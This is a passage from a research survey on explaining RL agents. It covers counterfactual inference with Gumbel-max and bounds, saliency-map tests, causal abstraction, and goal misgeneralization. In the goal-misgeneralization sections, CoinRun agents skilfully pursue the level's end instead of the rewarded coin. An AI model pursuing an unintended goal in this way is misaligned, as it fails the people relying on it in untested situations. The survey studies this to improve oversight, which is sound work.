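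Participants would then identify a planted flaw, predict the agent's actions in normal and abnormal situations, and try to make the agent take a given action in the simulator in as few steps as possible. If realism matters mainly for advice, the group shown impossible states should identify the flaw as well as the others but do worse at making the agent take the given action. If that group did as well as the others on all three tasks, it would be hard to justify waiting three minutes for a reachable state.

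Researchers can also test impossible states without participants. If deleting a ghost from a frame makes Pacman turn right, they can restore many saved games, let each continue until the ghost has moved away, and count how often Pacman then turns right at the same junction. A low count would mean that the right turn was the network's reaction to the edited frame rather than the agent's usual behavior when the ghost is away.

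## Whether one can know what would have happened in the same episode

Restoring a saved state and trying a different action shows what usually follows that action. After an accident, people tend to ask the narrower question of whether the other action would have prevented this accident.

Suppose the corridor robot drives fast down the short route on a wet morning and slips. An engineer could simulate 1,000 wet mornings with a slower robot and count the slips, but each run would sample new puddles. To learn what would have happened on this morning, the engineer has to keep the chance events that made the fast robot slip and change only the speed. That requires first inferring those events, which is the noise-inference step of the three-step procedure. Transition probabilities alone are not enough for this inference.

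### Two speeds and one slip

Suppose that on wet floors a fast robot slips with probability 0.8 and a slow one with probability 0.5, and that endless experiments have confirmed both figures. Every wet morning belongs to one of four types, depending on what would happen at each speed. Let x be the share of mornings on which the robot would slip at either speed. The other shares follow, because the top row must add up to 0.8 and the left column to 0.5:

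| | Slow robot would slip | Slow robot would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fast robot would slip | x | 0.8 − x |
| Fast robot would arrive | 0.5 − x | x − 0.3 |

No share can be negative, so x is at most 0.5 (from the bottom left cell) and at least 0.3 (from the bottom right). The fast robot did slip, so this morning belongs to the top row. The chance that a slow robot would have slipped too is therefore x/0.8, which lies between 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

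More experiments can't narrow this range, because the robot can drive at only one speed on any given morning. The counterfactual probability is therefore non-identifiable. Even someone who knows every transition probability exactly can't tell whether driving slowly would more likely than not have prevented the slip.

The answer depends on how slips at the two speeds are related:

| Relation between the speeds | Chance of a slow slip if the fast robot slipped | Chance of a slow slip if the fast robot arrived | Average over all wet mornings |
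|---|---|---|---|
| A slow robot slips only when a fast one would | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slips at the two speeds are unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A slow robot slips whenever a fast one would not | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first row is right if only the depth of the water matters, so that any puddle that makes a slow robot fail also makes a fast one fail. The last row is less natural but possible, for example if a fast robot can cross oily patches where a slow one loses its grip.

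### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, researchers usually assume a particular mechanism. The most popular one comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. It generates the next state in three steps:

1. For each possible next state j, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log u). This value follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
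2. Add log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of state j under the chosen action.
3. Select the state with the highest total.

This procedure reproduces the probabilities pⱼ exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, one samples values of g that fit what happened, replaces the probabilities with those for the other action, and again selects the outcome with the highest total.

For the robot, let D = g_slip − g_arrive. The fast robot slips if log 0.8 + g_slip is greater than log 0.2 + g_arrive, so it slips if D is above −1.39. The slow robot has equal chances of slipping and arriving, so it slips if D is above 0. Any value of D that makes the slow robot slip therefore makes the fast one slip too. This is the first row of the table, and the model's answer is 0.625.

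Oberst and Sontag chose this mechanism because some alternatives give strange answers. In one of their examples, one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a second action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Someone takes the first action and gets outcome 2. One mechanism that fits these probabilities implies that the second action would have led to outcome 3, even though outcome 3 is less likely under the second action and outcome 2 is just as likely.

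A property called counterfactual stability rules this out. Let i be the outcome that occurred and j any other outcome, with probabilities p under the actual action and p′ under the alternative. Stability requires that

if p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ, the alternative action would not have led to j

Under stability, the outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action makes j more likely relative to i. With two actions and two outcomes, this condition determines the answer. Slowing down makes the robot more likely to arrive, so on any morning when the fast robot arrives, the slow robot must arrive as well. The bottom left cell of the first table is then 0, which makes x equal to 0.5 and the answer 0.625.

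Oberst and Sontag used the model to check a sepsis treatment policy learned from 1,000 simulated patient records. They had hidden the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Standard evaluation methods rated the policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimate of its average performance was just as optimistic, because holding chance fixed doesn't correct a wrong model of the patients.

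The individual counterfactuals were more useful. In 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, a problem that a doctor reviewing the record would have seen.

### Objections to Gumbel-max

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't confirm that the Gumbel-max mechanism is the right one. They also prove that averaging the counterfactual returns over recorded episodes gives the new policy's ordinary expected return, just as every row of the robot's table averages to 0.5. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found that Gumbel-max closely matched the true average return in a grid world. Comparing averages is a useful check on the calculation,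 but a mechanism that was wrong about every episode could still match the true average.

Stability also permits some of the implausible answers it seems designed to exclude. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a disease with three outcomes:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

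Suppose an untreated patient has the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows the same patient to have had the "bad" outcome if treated, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. Haugh and Singal recommend adding the doctors' knowledge directly to the model, which seems a better basis for an answer than a general-purpose rule like stability.

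With more than two outcomes, stability doesn't determine the mechanism either. Haugh and Singal showed that Gumbel-max is not the only mechanism that satisfies it, which answered a question Oberst and Sontag had raised. A Gumbel-max answer therefore depends on assumptions beyond the stability that motivates it.

Lally and colleagues give an example of how these assumptions can affect counterfactual probabilities. From one state, an agent can reach states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it reaches state 1. From a different starting state, it would have reached state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. The observation seems to favour neither state 0 nor state 2, yet Gumbel-max raises the probability of state 2 from 0.6 to 0.65.

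They propose a further rule, counterfactual monotonicity. Under this rule, the observed outcome can't become less likely than its ordinary probability, and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely than its own. This keeps the probability at 0.6. But the rule is another untestable intuition, and someone who finds 0.65 acceptable has no reason to adopt it.

### Finding the best alternative sequence

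Tsirtsis and colleagues use Gumbel-max to find the best way to change at most k actions in a recorded episode. They first compute a counterfactual transition probability P̃ for every step, given what happened at that step. Under these probabilities, repeating the recorded actions always reproduces the recorded episode, so a new sequence can't look better just because a fresh simulation happened to go well.

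Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected return from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and takes the larger of two values at each step:

- keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
- switch to the best other action b: R(s, b) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, b) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Both sums run over the possible next states s′. With n states, m actions and T steps, the running time is proportional to n²mTk, so the search is practical when there are few states. The search returns a policy instead of a fixed list of actions, because the inferred noise leaves some uncertainty about which state a changed action would have led to, and the best later changes depend on that state.

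The researchers applied the method to 73 patients who had received between 10 and 20 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity and the actions were 11 themes for a session. Milder symptoms earned higher rewards. With up to three changes, the expected total reward rose by more than 3% for only 20% of patients.

Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to suggest that most therapists chose nearly the best themes. They may be right, but the model could also be too crude to reveal better choices. The researchers estimated its probabilities from the same small group of patients and, at each level of severity, excluded any theme that no therapist had tried.

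For one patient, three changes raised the expected total by 9.5%. The changes began when the patient's depression was worsening again, and mostly replaced sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which encourages rewarding activities. A clinical psychologist from the original trial found this sensible because restructuring is very difficult for patients with severe symptoms. Her judgement supports behavioural activation for such patients in general, but whether it would have helped this patient depends on the causal model. Tsirtsis and colleagues list their reliance on one particular model as a limitation.

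### Bounds instead of a single answer

An analyst with no good reason to choose one mechanism can compute the lowest and highest answers that any compatible mechanism gives. Haugh and Singal did this for a hypothetical court case in which an insurer wrongly refused to pay for a woman's mammograms and she died of breast cancer. The court wants to know the probability that regular scans would have saved her.

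The details of a patient's illness are evidence about whether earlier scans would have saved her. In the model, an undiagnosed invasive cancer kills with a probability of about 0.15 per period, and a treated one with a probability of about 0.01. A patient who died soon after starting treatment probably had an unusually aggressive cancer, so earlier scans would have been less likely to save her. An estimate for the average patient would not account for this. Computing the bounds took up to about two hours for histories of ten periods.

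General methods for computing such bounds become impractical as the number of states grows, because they have to consider every way of assigning a next state to each combination of state and action. The robot example has four such assignments, one for each cell of the first table. The therapy model, with 5 states and 11 actions, has 5⁵⁵, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Lally and colleagues proved that for MDPs the whole calculation reduces to short formulas. If the observed transition had probability p, and the alternative action leads to some outcome with probability q, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

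max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, these formulas give the same 0.375 and 0.625 as the table. Adding stability and monotonicity raises the lower bound to 0.5. The range doesn't shrink to the single value 0.625, because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred. Oberst and Sontag's argument also depends on stability holding on mornings when the fast robot arrives.

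The bounds are narrow when the environment is fairly predictable. Their average width was 0.08 in one grid world and 0.55 in a more random version of it. Lally and colleagues then looked for the policy with the best return under the least favourable mechanism. In a sepsis simulation, these policies had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for Gumbel-max policies. The comparison favours their method, since Gumbel-max policies aren't optimised for the worst case. For one patient record with a bad outcome, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

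These bounds still assume exact transition probabilities, which real data rarely provide. The follow-up paper *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows each probability to lie anywhere in a confidence interval. If we knew only that the fast robot slips with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85 and the slow one between 0.45 and 0.55, the range without further assumptions would widen to between 0.27 and 0.73.

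The follow-up also looks for the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a given expected return, whichever compatible model is true. In one grid-world episode, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most counterfactual paths, but none of those paths reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of the paths reached the goal.

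Gumbel-max often underestimated how many actions had to change. An explanation that one different action would have been enough can therefore be false under another mechanism that fits the data equally well. The robust method can instead require more changes than necessary.

### When chance events can be replayed

In a deterministic environment such as Sokoban, a different move from the same position has only one possible result, so one can answer the counterfactual question by rerunning the episode with that move. A simulator with random events can come close to this, because its random numbers come from a sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. In principle, one can reuse the sequence to find out which of the four types a simulated morning belonged to.

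Reusing the random seed often isn't enough to show what would have happened in the same episode. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using epidemic simulations. The program normally uses the next random number in the sequence for each event. If person 1 catches the disease, it uses one number for the infection and another for the incubation time, and person 2 gets the third. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation time and person 2 gets the second number. Person 2 may then fall ill only because the numbers have shifted. Changing an agent's action can shift them in the same way.

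Buffalo and colleagues address this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2". A placebo provides a partial test. If a vaccine with no effect changes anyone's illness, the two runs don't have the same chance events.

The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same across runs. In one of their examples, a patient sees a different health worker in the alternative run. The modeller can attach the random number to the appointment or to the pair of people, and this choice affects whether the patient gets infected.

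The same choice arises for the robot. If the label names only the morning, both speeds use the same random number. If the program makes a fast robot slip when that number is below 0.8 and a slow one slip when it is below 0.5, a robot that slipped when fast would also have slipped when slow with probability 0.625. If the label also includes the speed, the two slips are independent and the probability is 0.5. Both programs produce slips at the correct rates, so a replay shows only what would have happened in that simulator. An engineer needs a separate reason to believe that real puddles work the same way.

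For a real robot, it helps more to record some of the factors that the model treats as random. Suppose the robot had measured the depth of the water, and at that depth a fast robot slips 99% of the time and a slow one 10%. The formulas then put the probability that a slow robot would have slipped between 9% and 10%, whatever the mechanism.

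## Whether evidence from behaviour reveals what the agent computes

Recording the depth of the water would help explain why the robot slipped, but not why it chose the short route. That choice depends on the robot's network, which most explanation methods study only through the robot's actions. Different mechanisms can produce the same actions, so it can be true that the robot takes the long route on wet days but false that it is avoiding the wet floor.

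Two other robots could behave like the corridor robot. A camera robot ignores the lamp, looks at the floor and takes the long route when it sees water. A calculating robot reads the lamp, estimates the return of each route and picks the one with the higher return. As long as the bulb works, both take the same route as the corridor robot every day, so an observer can't tell the three apart. An experimenter who changes the lamp and the floor separately can identify the camera robot, but can't distinguish the calculating robot from the corridor robot, because the two match on every possible input.

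### Lamp or floor?

The table shows what each kind of method offers someone who wants to know whether a robot follows the lamp or avoids wet floors.

| Method | Result for a detour or a slip | Does it separate the two explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model of the environment | On a wet floor, the long route returns 7 and the short one 2 | No, because the model leaves out the policy |
| Surrogate tree | A rule that tests the lamp or the floor | No, because both rules fit normal records perfectly |
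| Counterfactual state | A similar state in which the robot takes the short route | Yes, if the search can change the lamp without the floor |
| Comparison with an expected action | The short route would have returned less | No, because this is true whatever the reason for the choice |
| Actual cause | Taking the short route caused the slip | No, unless the model already includes the policy's equation |
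| Activation edit | Overwriting one unit changes the route | Only with inputs in which lamp and floor differ |

Overwriting a unit's activation shows that the unit matters, but doesn't show what it responds to. For example, a unit that is 1 on wet days with a lit lamp could represent either the lamp or the floor. This explains the last row, which may be surprising because activation edits act directly on the network.

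A behavioural test can answer the question if it includes all four combinations:

| Lamp | Floor | Route if the robot follows the lamp | Route if it avoids wet floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | Wet | Long | Long |
| Dark | Dry | Short | Short |
| Lit | Dry | Long | Short |
| Dark | Wet | Short | Long |

Only the mismatched combinations are informative.

### Experiments on agents as black boxes

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran almost the same test in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. They trained agent A in mazes where the floor, sand or grass, always indicated which end had the pill, and agent B in mazes with every combination of floor and pill location. Both agents found the pill at least 98.7% of the time in mazes that paired floor and pill location as agent A's training mazes did.

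When the researchers moved the pill without regard to the floor, agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, but agent A only about half the time. Changing the floor determined agent A's turn about 99% of the time and made no difference to agent B. To calculate the effect of moving the pill to the left, they used

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

where T is the end the agent chooses, R is the pill's location, and the sum runs over the floor types f. One term requires mazes with the pill on the left and the "wrong" floor, which exist only if somebody creates them.

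A behavioural experiment can also show whether an agent relies on internal memory. In another maze, a tile at the start indicated which end held the reward. One agent had internal memory and the other had none, yet both chose correctly at least 97.7% of the time. The researchers suspected that the agent without memory was walking along one wall as a reminder of which end to choose. When they pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway through the maze, the agent with memory still chose correctly 99.6% of the time, while the other did so at most 10.7% of the time.

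The push showed that one network retained the cue, but it didn't show where or in what form the network stored it. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations don't refer to the agents' underlying mechanisms. They also point out that someone has to think of the right thing to vary. The floor was an obvious candidate in a nearly empty maze, but the right thing to vary may be much harder to identify in a realistic environment.

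### Testing what saliency maps seem to show

People often treat a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence an agent, as showing what the agent pays attention to. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims that relied on such maps to describe game-playing agents. Forty of them proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

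Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels, which can produce images the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game state, using versions of Atari games that let researchers set the position of every object. They then checked whether the saliency maps changed as the explanations implied.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and the map then highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker on one side and stronger on the other. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but it doesn't show that the agent wasn't aiming. Testing that would require checking whether the agent still sent the ball towards the tunnel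 after the tunnel moved.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance changed by different amounts depending on the change, often because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The saliency map correctly indicated that the display mattered to the agent, even though the display only reports past success. But it gave almost no indication of how the agent would respond to a different score.

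Atrey and colleagues also tested whether enemies became more salient as they approached, as the maps seemed to show. Across 1,000 frames, salience had no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies barely changed it. The three case studies support the authors' advice to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and to test those hypotheses by other means. All three used agents trained with the same algorithm, so they don't show how often saliency maps are misleading in general.

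### Agents that learned a correlated goal

Sometimes the mistaken explanation is about the agent's goal. CoinRun is a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Anyone watching would have said the agents wanted the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

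This is goal misgeneralization: in a new situation, the agent remains capable but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The researchers express the inference from behaviour to goal as

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) · P(goal)

Suppose we think a robot is equally likely to be following the lamp or avoiding wet floors. Both goals lead to the same routes on normal days, so after 1,000 such days each still has probability one half. The robot then takes the long route when the lamp is lit but the floor is dry. If the probability of that choice is 0.99 for a robot following the lamp and 0.01 for one avoiding wet floors, the probability that it is following the lamp rises to 0.99.

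The description "it runs to the end" fits both an agent that moves right and one that heads for the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it was moving right. Yet the critic, the network that estimates returns during training, assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. An explanation based on the critic would have identified the wrong goal, even though the critic had helped to train the agent.

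More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze task, agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin through further training on levels with coins in new places, where it received no reward information.

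*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. Suppose half of all days are wet and the lamp fails on 2% of those. On that 1% of days, the robot that follows the lamp gets a return 5 lower than the camera robot's. Its average return is therefore 8.45 instead of 8.5, a difference that training for a high average return hardly penalises. The paper's alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret across situations, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. On a wet floor with a dark lamp, the regret is 5 for the robot that follows the lamp and 0 for the camera robot.

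### How much a record of behaviour can predict

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far one can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its recorded behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the training environment.

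In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system knows exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors want to use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a particular level. Two different world models fit everything the system has done and seen. Under one, treatment 1 would succeed for these patients with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2. Under the other, treatment 1 would succeed with probability 0.4 and treatment 0 with probability 0.8, so nobody can tell from the record which treatment the system will choose.

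Let Y be 1 for success and z be the level at which the drug holds blood pressure. If the system sees nothing else before choosing, an observer can be sure that it will prefer treatment a to treatment b only if

P_a(Y = 1, z) + P_b(Y = 0, z) > 1

where P_a and P_b are the probabilities in the training environment under each treatment. Neither term can be larger than the probability of z. If that level occurred in at most half of cases under both treatments, the record can't rule out either choice. In the example it occurred in 40%, and the sum for preferring treatment 1 is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

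Records of behaviour from several environments narrow the possibilities. But the records can't rule out any choice if the agent knows only that something will change, and not how. The range of possibilities is also wider if the agent has learned a substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agents did.

These results concern predicting what an agent will do in a new environment from records of its past behaviour. Anyone who can put the agent in that environment can observe what it does. Bellot and colleagues claim that a world model describes the agent's behaviour, not that the network contains one.

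### Causal abstraction

Claims about behaviour and claims about internal computation can both be written as simplified causal models of the agent. "The lamp determines the route" is a model with an input and an output, and one can test it by changing the lamp. "The lamp makes the robot expect to slip, and that makes it take the long route" adds an inner variable, the robot's expectation of slipping, so testing it requires changing something inside the network.

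To do so, researchers use an alignment, which assigns each inner variable of the simple model to some part of the network's activations. They then perform an **interchange intervention**:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the base, but patch in the value that the aligned part takes on the source.
3. Do the same in the simple model, forcing the inner variable to the value it takes on the source.
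4. Compare the two outputs.

The simple model is a **causal abstraction** of the network under that alignment if the outputs match for every such intervention. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that values are copied from real inputs because the simple model then determines what those values mean. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested interventions for which the outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this as a measure of approximate abstraction.

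For example, suppose a robot has a lamp reading L, a camera reading F that is 1 when it sees water, and a battery reading C that is 1 when there is enough charge for a detour. It takes the long route if there is enough charge and either the lamp is lit or the camera sees water. Two networks could produce this behaviour:

- Network 1 computes h = max(L, F) and chooses the long route if h and C are both 1.
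- Network 2 computes m = min(L, C) and k = min(F, C), and chooses the long route if m or k is 1.

They choose the same route for all eight possible inputs. The hypothesis is that the robot first computes a hazard variable, H = max(L, F), and then checks the battery.

In the base case, the lamp is dark and the battery is charged. In the source case, the lamp is lit and the battery is low. The floor is dry and the robot takes the short route in both cases. H is 1 on the source, so forcing H to 1 on the base should produce the long route. In network 1, copying h from the source produces the long route. In network 2, m and k are 0 in both cases, so copying them changes nothing. The hypothesis therefore fits network 1 but is false of network 2, although no behavioural test could tell the networks apart.

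Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces, so they can't test the effect of any other value. In the calculating robot, the estimate for the long route is always 7, so there is no other value to copy. Overwriting it with 1 by hand would be more informative. The robot would then take the short route even with the lamp lit, because the short route's estimate of 2 would be higher. But this edit puts the network into a state it would never reach on its own, which is a standard objection to activation edits.

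### When the test is too easy to pass

Networks often spread a variable over many units. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for directions in activation space instead of individual units. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the method keeps the network and the simple model fixed and trains only the alignment. The alignment uses an invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates. The procedure applies φ, replaces some coordinates with those from the source, and applies φ⁻¹ to get back to activations. Training adjusts φ to make the network's outputs match the simple model's as often as possible.

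This creates a risk that the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any output. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that produce that answer. The result doesn't apply to Network 2 because it loses information about the lamp when the battery is low, but large networks usually keep much more information about their inputs.

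The problem also arises in practice. The researchers tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm under test first identifies the order of the names. With flexible maps, this algorithm matched even untrained models perfectly, although those models couldn't do the task.

Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test harder to pass. In the same experiments, linear maps matched the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but describes small recurrent networks that do. Many reinforcement learning agents, including the Sokoban players, are small recurrent networks,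 so a failed linear test may only mean that the agent stores the variable non-linearly.

A better safeguard is to test the alignment on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy fell to a low level. It also makes sense to run the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as well, the result is not evidence of what the agent learned.

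### Who needs more than behaviour?

Someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do can reasonably ignore the difference between networks 1 and 2, because the two networks will never act differently. Behavioural tests also work on agents whose networks are secret, and they measure what users care about. Inspecting a network does not guarantee a correct explanation either, because the network may not use the information that a probe finds in it.

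In aircraft control, Rountree and colleagues found that an earlier system, which attached named concepts such as "climb" to a trained network, predicted those concepts with 91% to 98% accuracy. Two of the four concepts applied at any moment, but those two accounted for only 50% of the concepts' total effect on the output, the same share as if all four had equal effects. Their own system raised this share to 94.5%, but that figure applies to the layers they added, not to how the original network made its decisions.

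*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that an agent need not store a goal internally, because goal-directed behaviour can arise from its interaction with the environment. A CoinRun agent that runs right may have no representation of the end of the level. In that case, "it wants to reach the end" would be a useful summary of its behaviour, but searching its activations for the goal would be a mistake.

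The best reason to learn what an agent computes is that users often have to rely on it in situations nobody has tested. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect rewards that were always in the southern part of a room. It succeeded 96.5% of the time when the reward was in the south, but only 23% of the time when they moved it to the north. They could find this failure by moving the reward, but nobody can stage every situation that a car or a medical system will meet. Knowing what the network computes gives users a reason to expect one behaviour rather than another in situations they can't test.

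Internal evidence can also change how we interpret a failure. An agent that misses its goal may be incompetent, or it may be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a language model's picture of a grid world from its activations, then judges its moves against both that picture and the real grid.

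Internal explanations, like behavioural evidence, are limited by the inputs used to test them. A pathway that stayed inactive in every experiment could still determine what the agent does in a new situation. If an agent can face only a few situations, testing all of them provides better evidence than any account of its network. If there are too many to test, internal evidence is useful provided it improves predictions about situations that the investigators did not use to develop the explanation.

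### An experiment with both kinds of intervention

One could test whether behaviour reveals what an agent computes by training a robot with the lamp, camera and battery readings from the example above. Suppose two investigators agree that the robot takes the long route when it has enough charge and either cue indicates water. One thinks the network adds the two cues into a single hazard estimate. The other thinks each cue has its own threshold and its own pathway to the decision.

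1. Test all eight combinations of lamp, floor and battery, to confirm that the robot behaves as both investigators expect.
2. Use half of the available corridor designs to find a linear alignment for the hazard estimate, and then fix it. Repeat the search on an untrained network for comparison.
3. In the remaining corridors, copy the aligned part from runs with a lit lamp and a low battery into runs with a dark lamp, a dry floor and a charged battery. Do the same with runs in which only the camera sees water. If there is a single estimate, both should send the robot down the long route.
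4. Have both investigators predict what the robot will do with a dim lamp and a slightly damp floor, each too weak to cause a detour alone. If the network adds the cues, together they may be enough. If each cue has its own threshold, the robot should take the short route.
5. Run the robot in those conditions.

A third investigator, who has seen only the results of the first step, should also make predictions. One correct prediction could be luck, so the experiment would need many retrained robots and many kinds of unfamiliar situation. If the interchange results consistently led to better predictions than the behavioural results alone, users who must rely on such a robot in untested conditions would have good reason to ask for interchange results. Otherwise, a behavioural rule would be enough for predicting what this kind of robot does, even if the rule described the network wrongly.
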